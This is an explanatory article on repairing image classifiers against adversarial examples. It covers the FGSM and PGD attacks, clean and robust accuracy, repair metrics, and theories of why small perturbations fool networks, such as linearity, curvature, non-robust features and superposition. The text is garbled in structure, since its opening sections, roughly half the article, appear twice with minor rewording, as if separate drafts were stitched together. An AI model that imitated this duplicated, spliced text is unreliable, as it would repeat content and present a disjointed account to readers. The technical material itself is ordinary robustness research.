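# Repairing image classifiers with small sets of adversarial examples

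## Image classifiers, adversarial examples and what counts as a repair

An image classifier is a program that gives a digital picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "the digit 7". Most are neural networks, which learn from pictures labelled by people. Such a network can label nearly every ordinary picture correctly and still mislabel one that someone has altered too slightly for a person to notice. The altered picture is called an adversarial example.

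The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the developer repeatedly generates images that fool the current network and trains it on them. This takes a lot of computation. An alternative that needs less is to take a network that already works and repair it with a few of the images that fool it. Zhao and Kronqvist (2024), in *A constrained optimization approach to improve robustness of neural networks*, reported large gains from only 10 to 50 such images on MNIST and CIFAR-10, two standard image collections. Researchers have used "gains" and "few" to mean quite different things, so how good that result is depends partly on the definitions.

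### From pixels to scores

A computer stores a greyscale picture as a grid of brightness values, one per pixel, and a colour picture as three such grids, for red, green and blue. With 8 bits per value, the values are whole numbers from 0 to 255. Programs often divide them by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. The full list of values is the classifier's input, x.

The network passes x through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers that reach it, adds a constant (a bias) to each sum, and applies a simple non-linear function to the results. A common choice of function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the answer. Zhao and Kronqvist write fᵢ(x; w) for the score of class i, where w is the list of all the weights and biases, so the classifier is

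C(x; w) = the class i with the largest fᵢ(x; w).

The classifier's answer depends only on how the scores rank. Suppose a picture shows a 7, and the classifier gives "7" a score of 4.1 and the runner-up, "1", a score of 3.9. The answer is correct, with a logit margin of 0.2, which is the correct class's score minus the highest other score ("logit" is the usual word for a raw score). An attacker tries to push this margin below zero, and a repair is meant to bring it back above zero.

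Training sets a network's weights and biases using a loss, L(w; x, y), a number that is small when the network scores the correct class y well above the others. Zhao and Kronqvist's smallest network has 40,908 weights and biases and their largest has 174,970, so both are tiny by current standards. The common cross-entropy loss turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, then takes minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01, and 0.01 gives about 4.6.

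The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is a list of slopes, one per weight, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases, with the picture held fixed. Training repeatedly moves the weights slightly against this gradient. The gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, holds the weights fixed and has one entry per pixel value. An attacker can use it to choose which pixels to brighten and which to darken to increase the loss. Backpropagation, the algorithm that makes training practical, computes both gradients, so anyone who can train a network already has most of the tools needed to attack it.

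### The two datasets

MNIST consists of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, 0 to 9. Each image is greyscale and measures 28 by 28 pixels (784 values). The images are nearly black and white. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) note in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that each pixel roughly encodes "ink" or "no ink".

CIFAR-10 is harder to classify. According to Krizhevsky, who created it with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, it holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 values each. The ten classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The training set has 50,000 images, and the test set has 10,000, exactly 1,000 per class. In both datasets, a single test image changes accuracy by 0.01 percentage points.

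### What the attacker may change

Take an image x with true label y that the network classifies correctly. An altered image x̃ is an adversarial example for that network if

‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ ε and C(x̃; w) ≠ y.

The perturbation budget ε is the largest change allowed, as measured by the norm ‖·‖. Zhao and Kronqvist's definition also requires the original image x to come from the training set. They repair on altered training images and test on altered test images, so their gains can't come from memorising the test images.

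The definition assumes that the true label stays the same everywhere within the budget, which is false if ε is too large. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may shift every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, and no classifier could be robust to that.

Most of the work on small repair sets uses the ℓ∞ norm, which measures the largest change to any single value. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker may change every pixel by up to ε. With ε = 0.1 on MNIST, a mid-grey pixel at 0.5 can end up between 0.4 and 0.6, a change of about 25 of the 255 brightness steps in either direction. A background pixel at 0 can rise to 0.1 but can't fall, because attacks clip their results to the valid range (*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a 2019 review). A sharp-eyed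 viewer might see a change of 0.1 on a flat background, so "imperceptible" is imprecise for MNIST, but nobody would read a different digit. Goodfellow and colleagues found that people read digits without difficulty even at ε = 0.25.

On CIFAR-10 the usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, or about 0.031, so a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. Zhao and Kronqvist normalise the CIFAR-10 values by subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation of about 0.2, but they do not say whether 8/255 applies before or after that step. An attacker could change each value by up to 8 brightness levels if it applies before, but only by about 1.6 if it applies after, which would be a much weaker attack.

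The ℓ2 norm of a perturbation is its straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A common ℓ2 limit on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which lets an attacker change all 3,072 values by about 2.3 levels each, or a single value by half the full range. An ℓ∞ attack that changes every value by the full 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. A robustness figure for one norm is therefore little direct evidence of robustness under the other.

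### Two ways to find an adversarial example

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(w; x, y)).

The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry and ignores its size. With ε = 0.1, a pixel with the value 0.40 and a gradient entry of −3.1 drops to 0.30, while a neighbouring pixel with an entry of only +0.002 still rises by the full 0.1. FGSM needs only one pass of backpropagation and works well against undefended networks. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, one of the networks that Goodfellow and colleagues tested misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. Carlini and Wagner stress in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that FGSM was designed to be fast, not to find the smallest perturbation that works.

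Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size α and computes a new gradient at each one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(w; xᵗ, y)) ).

Here xᵗ is the image after t steps, and Π (the projection) moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. For an ℓ∞ budget, this means clipping each value to within ε of its original value. Because the gradient changes between steps, a pixel that brightened at first may darken later, and PGD can follow bends in the loss that a single FGSM step overshoots. Mądry and colleagues start from a random point inside the budget. They also treat the attack and training as the two halves of a min-max problem.

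But "PGD" covers attacks of very different strengths. On MNIST, Zhao and Kronqvist run 50 steps of 0.01 within a budget of 0.1, which gives the attack ample room to search. On CIFAR-10, they run 3 steps of 3/255 within a budget of 8/255, so the attack can barely reach the edge of its budget. Mądry and colleagues allow 0.3 on MNIST, three times Zhao and Kronqvist's budget, and use 20 steps in their hardest CIFAR-10 test.

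### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Before repair, Zhao and Kronqvist's two MNIST networks had clean accuracies of 97.81% and 98.55%, and their CIFAR-10 network had 82.79%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports 99.5% for the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model, so the CIFAR-10 repair began from a fairly weak classifier.

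Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under a specified attack with a specified budget. It depends on both the attack and the budget. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attack and measured 87.3% accuracy on clean images. With the same budget for each attack, the network's accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD.

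Measured robust accuracy can also overestimate a network's true robust accuracy, but not underestimate it, because an attack may miss adversarial examples that exist. Computing the exact figure is an NP-complete problem and is impractical for large networks. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) attributes frequent overestimates of robustness to error-prone evaluation. Its public leaderboard scores every model with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's survey has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy against AutoAttack at 8/255.

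### What a repair has to do

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, define repair as modifying a trained network so that it satisfies a stated requirement it would otherwise violate. The repaired network should also still perform its original task well. Retraining from scratch with the troublesome inputs added is an alternative, but it is slow, needs the original data and can introduce new errors.

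Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, supply the most useful bookkeeping. The repair set is the collection of inputs that the repair must correct, and efficacy is the share of them that the repaired network gets right. Two further measurements use inputs outside the repair set:

generalisation = accuracy after repair − accuracy before, on inputs similar to the repair set;

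drawdown = accuracy before repair − accuracy after, on inputs unlike the repair set.

One example is a digit classifier with 96.5% accuracy on ordinary MNIST test images and 19.5% on images with artificial fog. The repair set contained 100 digits, each under every amount of fog from none to full. In one version of the repair, accuracy on 10,000 other foggy images rose to 65.5%, a generalisation of 46 points. Accuracy on clear images fell to 90.6%, a drawdown of 5.9 points. Efficacy, meaning success on the repair set, is not enough on its own. One run of ordinary fine-tuning (more gradient descent, on the repair inputs alone) used sampled images of ten foggy digits. It fixed everything in its repair set and gained 4.2 points on other foggy images, but lost 56 points on clear ones.

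Drawdown in this form is a net figure, so a repair that breaks 200 test images and fixes 200 others has a drawdown of zero.

For an adversarial repair, generalisation would naturally mean the rise in robust accuracy on test images, and drawdown would mean the fall in clean accuracy. I think these definitions hide a difficulty, because an attacker makes an adversarial example against one particular set of weights, whereas a foggy image does not depend on the network.

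## Image classifiers, adversarial examples and what counts as a repair

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "the digit 7". Most are neural networks trained on pictures that people have labelled. Such a network can label nearly every ordinary picture correctly and still mislabel one that someone has altered too slightly for a person to notice. The altered picture is called an adversarial example.

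The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the current network throughout training and trains it on the resulting images. This takes a lot of computation. It takes less to start from a network that already works and repair it with a few of the images that fool it. Zhao and Kronqvist (2024), in *A constrained optimization approach to improve robustness of neural networks*, reported large gains from only 10 to 50 such images on MNIST and CIFAR-10, two standard collections of test pictures. How good that result is depends partly on what "gains" and "few" mean, and researchers have used both words quite differently.

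### From pixels to scores

A computer stores a greyscale picture as a grid of brightness values, one per pixel, and a colour picture as three such grids, for red, green and blue. An 8-bit value is a whole number from 0 to 255, which programs often divide by 255 to get a number from 0 to 1. The classifier's input, x, is the whole list of values.

The network passes x through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers that reach it, adds a constant (a bias) to each sum, and applies a simple non-linear function to the results. A common choice of function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the answer. Zhao and Kronqvist write fᵢ(x; w) for the score of class i, where w is the list of all the weights and biases, so the classifier is

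C(x; w) = the class i with the largest fᵢ(x; w).

The classifier chooses the class with the highest raw score, or logit. The logit margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit. For example, if a picture shows a 7 and the logits are 4.1 for "7" and 3.9 for the runner-up, "1", the classifier is right by a margin of 0.2. An attacker tries to push the margin below zero, and a repair tries to bring it back above zero.

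The networks in Zhao and Kronqvist's experiments have between 40,908 and 174,970 weights and biases, which is tiny by current standards. Training chooses these values using a loss, L(w; x, y), a number that is small when the network favours the correct class y. The common cross-entropy loss turns the network's scores into probabilities that add up to one, then takes minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6.

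A gradient is a list of slopes. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights has one entry per weight, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases, with the picture held fixed. Training repeatedly moves the weights a small step against this gradient. The gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, holds the weights fixed and has one entry per pixel value. It shows which pixels to brighten and which to darken to increase the loss. The backpropagation algorithm used in training can compute both gradients, so anyone who can train a network already has most of the tools needed to attack it.

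### The two datasets

MNIST consists of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, 0 to 9. Each image is greyscale and measures 28 by 28 pixels (784 values). The images are nearly black and white, with each pixel roughly encoding "ink" or "no ink" (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*).

CIFAR-10 is a harder dataset, created by Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton. According to Krizhevsky, it holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 values each. The ten classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The training set has 50,000 images, and the test set has 10,000, exactly 1,000 per class. In both datasets, one test image accounts for 0.01 percentage points of accuracy.

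### What the attacker may change

Take an image x with true label y that the network classifies correctly. An altered image x̃ is an adversarial example for that network if

‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ ε and C(x̃; w) ≠ y.

The perturbation budget ε is the largest change allowed, measured by the norm ‖·‖. Zhao and Kronqvist also require x to come from the training set. They repair the classifier with altered training images and test it on altered test images, so memorising the repair images would not by itself improve the test results.

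The definition makes sense only if every image within the budget has the same true label, which is not the case when ε is too large. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker allowed to shift every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which would defeat any classifier.

Zhao and Kronqvist use the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker may change every pixel by up to ε. With ε = 0.1 on MNIST, a mid-grey pixel at 0.5 can move to anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, a shift of up to about 25 of the 255 brightness steps in either direction. A background pixel at 0 can rise to 0.1 but can't fall, because attacks clip their results to the valid range, as described in the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*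 (2019). A sharp-eyed viewer might see a change of 0.1 on a flat background, so "imperceptible" is only loosely accurate for MNIST, but nobody would read a different digit. According to Goodfellow and colleagues, people read the digits without difficulty even at ε = 0.25.

On CIFAR-10 the usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, or about 0.031, which lets an attacker change a red value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128. Zhao and Kronqvist normalise the CIFAR-10 values by subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation of about 0.2, and they do not say whether 8/255 applies before or after that step. The attacker can change each value by up to 8 brightness levels if it applies before, but only by about 1.6 if it applies after, which makes the attack much weaker.

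The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A common ℓ2 limit on CIFAR-10 is 0.5. An attacker who spreads the change evenly over all 3,072 values can move each by only about 2.3 levels, while one who changes a single value can move it by half the full range. An ℓ∞ attack that changes every value by the full 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. So a robustness figure for one norm doesn't translate directly into a figure for the other.

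### Two ways to find an adversarial example

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(w; x, y)).

The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry. With ε = 0.1, a pixel with the value 0.40 and a gradient entry of −3.1 drops to 0.30, while a neighbouring pixel with an entry of +0.002 still rises by the full 0.1. The attack needs only one gradient and works well against undefended networks. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, one of the networks in the original experiments misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. Carlini and Wagner stress in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that FGSM is designed for speed, not to find the smallest perturbation that works.

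Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size α and computes a new gradient at each one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(w; xᵗ, y)) ).

Here xᵗ is the image after t steps, and the projection Π moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. For an ℓ∞ budget, that means clipping each value to within ε of its original value. Because the gradient changes between steps, a pixel that brightened at first may darken later, and PGD can follow curves in the loss that a single FGSM step overshoots. Mądry and colleagues start from a random point inside the budget. They also treat the attack and training as the two halves of a min-max problem.

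Attacks called "PGD" vary widely in strength. On MNIST, Zhao and Kronqvist run 50 steps of 0.01 within a budget of 0.1, which gives the attack ample room to explore. On CIFAR-10 they run 3 steps of 3/255 within a budget of 8/255, so an attack that starts at the original image can barely reach the edge of its budget. Mądry and colleagues allow a budget of 0.3 on MNIST, three times as large, and their hardest CIFAR-10 test takes 20 steps.

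### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Before repair, Zhao and Kronqvist's two MNIST networks had clean accuracies of 97.81% and 98.55%, and their CIFAR-10 network had 82.79%. Their CIFAR-10 network was fairly weak, since the best ordinary model for that dataset reaches 99.5% (Bunzel, 2026, *VanillaBench*).

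Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under a specified attack and perturbation budget. It depends considerably on the attack. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attack and measured 87.3% clean accuracy. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD, all with the same perturbation budget.

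Measured robust accuracy can be too high but not too low, because an attack may miss an adversarial example that exists. Computing the exact figure is an NP-complete problem and in practice infeasible for large networks. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) warn in *RobustBench* that error-prone evaluation leads researchers to overestimate robustness. Their public leaderboard scores models with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's survey has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

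### What a repair has to do

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, define repair as modifying a trained network so that it satisfies a stated requirement it would otherwise violate. The repaired network should also still perform its ordinary task well. An alternative is to retrain the network with the inputs that cause violations added to the training data, but this is slow, needs the original data and can introduce new errors.

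The most useful bookkeeping comes from Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*. The repair set is the collection of inputs that the repair must correct, and efficacy is the share of them that the repaired network gets right. Two further measurements use inputs outside the repair set:

generalisation = accuracy after repair − accuracy before, on inputs similar to the repair set;

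drawdown = accuracy before repair − accuracy after, on inputs unlike the repair set.

One example is a digit classifier with 96.5% accuracy on ordinary MNIST test images and 19.5% on images with artificial fog. It was repaired on 100 digits, each under every amount of fog from none to full. In one version of the repair, accuracy on a separate set of 10,000 foggy images rose to 65.5%, a generalisation of 46 points. Accuracy on clear images fell to 90.6%, a drawdown of 5.9 points. Results from ordinary fine-tuning (more gradient descent, on the repair inputs alone) show why efficacy, or success on the repair set, is not enough. One fine-tuning run used ten digits, each sampled at different amounts of fog. It corrected every image in its repair set and gained 4.2 points on other foggy images, but lost 56 points on clear ones.

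Drawdown in this form is a net figure, so it is zero if a repair makes the classifier mislabel 200 test images it previously got right and corrects its labels for 200 others.

For an adversarial repair, generalisation is naturally measured by the rise in robust accuracy on test images, and drawdown by the fall in clean accuracy. But while a foggy image stays the same when the network changes, an attacker makes an adversarial example against one particular set of weights. Once the weights change, the old examples may stop working even though new ones lie close by. Examples made against other weights can be much weaker. In Mądry and colleagues' tests, a CIFAR-10 network scored 50.0% under 7-step PGD, but 86.0% when the perturbations came from an ordinarily trained copy of the network. A fair test of a repair therefore has to generate new attacks against the repaired network.

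### Three different "small sets"

The phrase "a small set" has at least three uses in this literature, and the sizes differ by orders of magnitude.

Zhao and Kronqvist's small set is a fixed list of 10 to 50 adversarial images. They run PGD on the training images, sort the results by how badly the network misclassifies them, and keep the worst one to five for each class. The repair only has to make the network classify these images correctly. The method still uses a larger dataset, because choosing the list requires an attack on the training set and the repair also tracks the loss on the clean training images.

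Other researchers use a subset of the training images and attack it again at every pass. *On Adversarial Training Without Perturbing All Examples* (Losch, Omran and colleagues, 2024) splits the training set in two beforehand, attacks only the images in one part, and trains on both. In one group of experiments, the attacked part is a single CIFAR-10 class of 5,000 images. Each pass therefore produces 5,000 new adversarial images, 100 times as many as the 50 in Zhao and Kronqvist's largest repair set. The paper's main result is that attacking half the training data recovers most of the benefit of attacking all of it. Half of CIFAR-10's training data is 25,000 images, so this result is not evidence that 50 would be enough.

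Some variants pick images by vulnerability. *Do we need entire training data for adversarial training?* (2023) describes running a simple attack on every training image, then doing adversarial training on only the images most prone to attack. The method in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) ranks the images within each small batch by how sharply the network's output changes under small input changes, and attacks only the top share. Losch and colleagues observe that methods that choose images during training don't guarantee that any image will be left unattacked throughout, so the "subset" may end up being the whole training set.

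Adversarial examples can also be used for repair as a growing list of counterexamples. A counterexample is an input on which the network violates the stated requirement, and when the requirement is robustness, that input is an adversarial example. Boetius and colleagues study a loop that repeatedly adjusts the network to satisfy the requirement on every counterexample collected so far, then searches the adjusted network for another to add to the list. The length of the list is not chosen in advance. If the search uses a verifier, a program that either finds a counterexample or proves that none exists, then when the loop stops, the network has been proved to meet the requirement. PGD is faster, but a counterexample may still exist when it finds none. Boetius and colleagues proved that the loop always stops for some simpler models, such as linear classifiers, but could not settle whether it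 does for neural networks under the usual robustness requirement.

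## Why tiny perturbations change a classifier's answer

A picture has hundreds or thousands of pixels, and an attacker may change all of them at once. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that changing many pixels slightly is enough to produce adversarial examples, even for a classifier that only adds up weighted pixels. Other researchers have since attributed adversarial examples to the shape of the boundaries between classes, the size of the regions inside them, patterns in the data that people don't notice, and features that share neurons. The important difference for repair is how much, under each account, the perturbations that fool the classifier on one image have in common with those that fool it on another.

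### A sum of small changes

Take a classifier with no hidden layers that separates 7s from 1s. It multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and a bias b, and answers "7" if the total is positive. When an attacker adds a perturbation η to the image x, the score becomes

w·(x + η) + b = (w·x + b) + w·η.

The last term does not depend on the image. If an attacker can change each pixel by at most ε (an ℓ∞ budget), they lower the score of a 7 the most by moving every pixel by ε against the sign of its weight. This reduces the score by ε·m·n, where n is the number of pixels and m is the average absolute weight.

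With 784 pixels, an average weight size of 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the score falls by 0.1 × 0.05 × 784 = 3.92. Each pixel contributes only about 0.005, but all the contributions lower the score. An image of a 7 that the classifier got right with a score of 3 now scores −0.92, so the classifier labels it a 1.

Suppose the attacker instead tosses a coin for each pixel to decide whether to brighten or darken it by 0.1. Most of the contributions cancel. Their sum is zero on average, and its typical size grows only with the square root of the number of pixels. If the weights are all about 0.05 in size, that typical size is 0.1 × 0.05 × √784 = 0.14. The aligned perturbation changes each pixel by the same amount but has 28 times the effect. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the ratio is about 55. So a classifier can cope well with random noise and still fail badly under attack.

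On MNIST, the figure of 3.92 somewhat overstates what an attacker can achieve. Most pixels are near 0 or 1, so clipping blocks roughly half of the intended changes, but the rest still produce a fall of about 2.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear classifier of this kind on images of 3s and 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean images to 99% on images perturbed at ε = 0.25. Deep networks are not linear, but designers choose components such as ReLU partly because they behave almost linearly, which makes training easier. When the researchers moved one MNIST image along the attack direction, a deep network's class scores changed almost linearly with distance. Training on random noise gave almost no protection, as expected if random changes mostly cancel when summed. Networks trained that way still misclassified 86% to 90% of FGSM images, about as many as networks trained without noise.

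One objection to the linear account is that the clean score is also a sum over 784 pixels, so it can grow with image size just as the attack's effect does. High dimension alone therefore can't explain the vulnerability. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, report that Tanay and Griffin used toy problems to dispute the linear account and blamed overfitting instead. The loss is also only approximately linear. If it were exactly linear within the perturbation budget, one FGSM step would do as much damage as any number of PGD steps, but Mądry and colleagues' robust network scored about ten points lower against 20-step PGD than against FGSM.

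### Curved boundaries and oversized regions

The decision boundary between two classes is the set of images on which their scores tie. If the boundary were flat, moving an image towards it could change the classifier's answer, but moving parallel to it could not. If the boundary bends towards the image along some direction, a step in that direction can also cross it.

In *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured how the decision boundary bends in two CIFAR-10 networks. For each of 1,000 images, they found the nearest point on the boundary and computed the curvature there in every direction. The boundary was almost flat in most directions and strongly curved in a few. They then combined the most curved directions around 100 training images into a common set and found that the boundary also curved along these directions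 near images they had not used.

The 200 most important shared directions make up 6.5% of all 3,072. A random perturbation has about 0.25 of its length in the subspace they span, which is the square root of 6.5%. Adversarial perturbations had 0.64 of their length there for one network and 0.60 for the other. Noise confined to the subspace also caused far more errors than equally large noise outside it.

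*Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) suggested suppressing these shared directions. But Jetley and colleagues showed that the network also uses them to classify ordinary images. When they kept only the components of each image along the most curved directions, the network retained much of its accuracy. It retained far less when they kept only the components along the flattest directions. In one CIFAR-10 network, adding a faint diamond pattern to almost any picture pushed the answer towards "frog".

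They also tried removing fine detail by shrinking photographs from ImageNet, a large collection usually with 1,000 classes, from 227 to 100 pixels a side and enlarging them again. The share of images fooled by existing perturbations fell from 100% to 41.65%, but accuracy also fell, from 57.75% to 48.10%. Perturbations ten times as strong, though still small relative to the image, fooled 88.3%. Jetley and colleagues found much the same directions from simple gradients, without measuring curvature. Curvature may therefore be a good marker of the vulnerable directions without causing the vulnerability.

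A more recent geometric explanation concerns the whole region of image space that a network assigns to a class. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and adjusted it until a network was over 90% confident that it showed, say, a cat. They repeated this many times and estimated how many dimensions the resulting images occupied. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the estimate was about 3,060 of the 3,072 available, whereas real photographs of one class occupied 10 to 20, depending on the method. If the "cat" region extends along nearly every dimension of image space, every image of a dog is close to it, so a tiny perturbation can move the image there.

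Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional regions, though even the most robust network's regions had about 250 dimensions, compared with 10 for photographs by the same measure. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks that high dimension explains fragility, because the measured dimension partly reflects fragility itself. The search stops as soon as the network is confident, and a fragile network becomes confident after only a small change. Its samples therefore stay close to the noise they started from, which already fills almost every dimension.

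### Patterns that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the fragile directions carry real information about the class. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robust if it still does so after the worst allowed perturbation δ:

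useful: E[ y·f(x) ] > 0

robust: E[ min over δ of y·f(x + δ) ] > 0.

A pointed ear might be a robust feature for recognizing cats, while a faint texture might be useful but not robust, because an attacker can reverse it without visibly changing the picture. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor the ear over the texture.

In their main experiment, they took each CIFAR-10 training image, picked a target class at random, and perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary network classified it as the target. They then relabelled the image with that class, so a dog with an invisible "cat" perturbation went into the new training set as a cat. Nearly all of the new labels look wrong to a person.

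A new network trained only on these images reached 63.3% accuracy on ordinary, correctly labelled test images, compared with 10% by chance and 95.3% after normal training. In a harder version, a fixed rule assigned each true class a single wrong label, so visible dog features, for example, always went with the same wrong label. The new network still reached 43.7%. The perturbations must have contained something that also predicts the class of real photographs.

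Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both versions in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% and 33.4%. They also repeated a counterexample from Nakkiran, who designed perturbations to fool one network without affecting other, identically trained networks. Training on relabelled images of that kind gave 11.3% and 7.8%, which is no better than guessing. So some adversarial examples exploit useful patterns, while others exploit quirks of one set of weights. Crawford and colleagues call these quirks "adversarial bugs".

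To estimate how common bugs are, they attacked one CIFAR-10 network and showed the results to four others trained from different random starting points. They counted an example as a likely bug if it changed the four networks' combined output by less than a tenth of the usual difference between clean images of the two classes. For an ordinary network, the share of successful attacks that met this test depended heavily on the perturbation budget:

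| Budget (ℓ∞) | Likely bugs among successful attacks |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% |

The cut-off of a tenth is arbitrary, and Crawford and colleagues expect a gradual transition between the two types, but the trend is still clear. At the usual CIFAR-10 budget, attacks on an ordinary network almost always use patterns that other networks share. For an adversarially trained network at 8/255, likely bugs made up 36.6% of the attacks that still succeeded.

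The features account is also disputed over whether robust features are enough to make a network robust. Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that kept mainly robust features, and ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust network. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, the network had 42.2% robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where adversarial training gave 61.6%. By their account, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), which questions whether the fragile features are useful, treats this gap as a sign that robust features alone are not enough. Crawford and colleagues' own explanation is that ordinary training found fragile patterns again even in the cleaned-up images. If they are right, further training on clean images alone could undo some of the robustness gained by a repair.

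### Features that share neurons

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) starts from the idea that a layer can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. This arrangement, called superposition, works well when only a few features are active at a time, because the overlaps then cause little interference.

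An attacker can activate many overlapping features together. Suppose 80 features each overlap a target feature by 0.05, and the attacker raises each by 0.1. Each adds 0.005 to the target, for a total of 0.4. This is the same sum as in the linear account, with features in place of pixels, and the attacker can repeat it at every layer.

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on toy networks that compressed 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstructed them. Making the features rarer led the networks to store more of them in superposition, and the networks became more vulnerable. Adversarial training, in turn, reduced the superposition. Nobody has a way to vary superposition directly in a real image classifier. For ResNet18, a standard image network, they used a proxy for superposition, measuring how accurately a second network could rebuild ResNet18's internal activity from a few features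 at a time. The reconstructions were more accurate for robust versions of ResNet18, which suggests that their features overlap less. PGD images also activated about 2.8 times as many features as clean images in the last group of layers. Both results fit the theory, but neither shows that superposition causes the errors. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that the formula for the attack does not establish this either.

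Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to connect this account with that of Ilyas and colleagues. He gave a toy network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, which represented non-robust features. Adversarial training discarded exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity tested. The set-up made this result likely. The attack budget works out at roughly 1 or more, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so the attacker could overwhelm any of them.

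These accounts can all be true at once. A faint texture can predict the class, share neurons with other features and lie along a direction in which the boundary bends. Small changes to many pixels can add up to reverse that texture.

### One perturbation, many images and many networks

An attacker can use the same perturbation on many images. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single pattern that would change a network's answer on most ImageNet photographs. Their algorithm starts with a blank pattern and goes through a set of images one by one. Whenever the current pattern fails to change the network's answer on an image, the algorithm finds the smallest extra change that would, adds it to the pattern, and trims the result to stay within the size limit.

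When patterns could change each pixel by at most 10 brightness steps out of 255, the best pattern for each of six networks, built from 10,000 images, changed the network's answer on 78% to 94% of 50,000 new photographs. A pattern built from only 500 images still fooled one network on over 30% of new images, even though ImageNet has 1,000 classes and at least half of them contributed no image.

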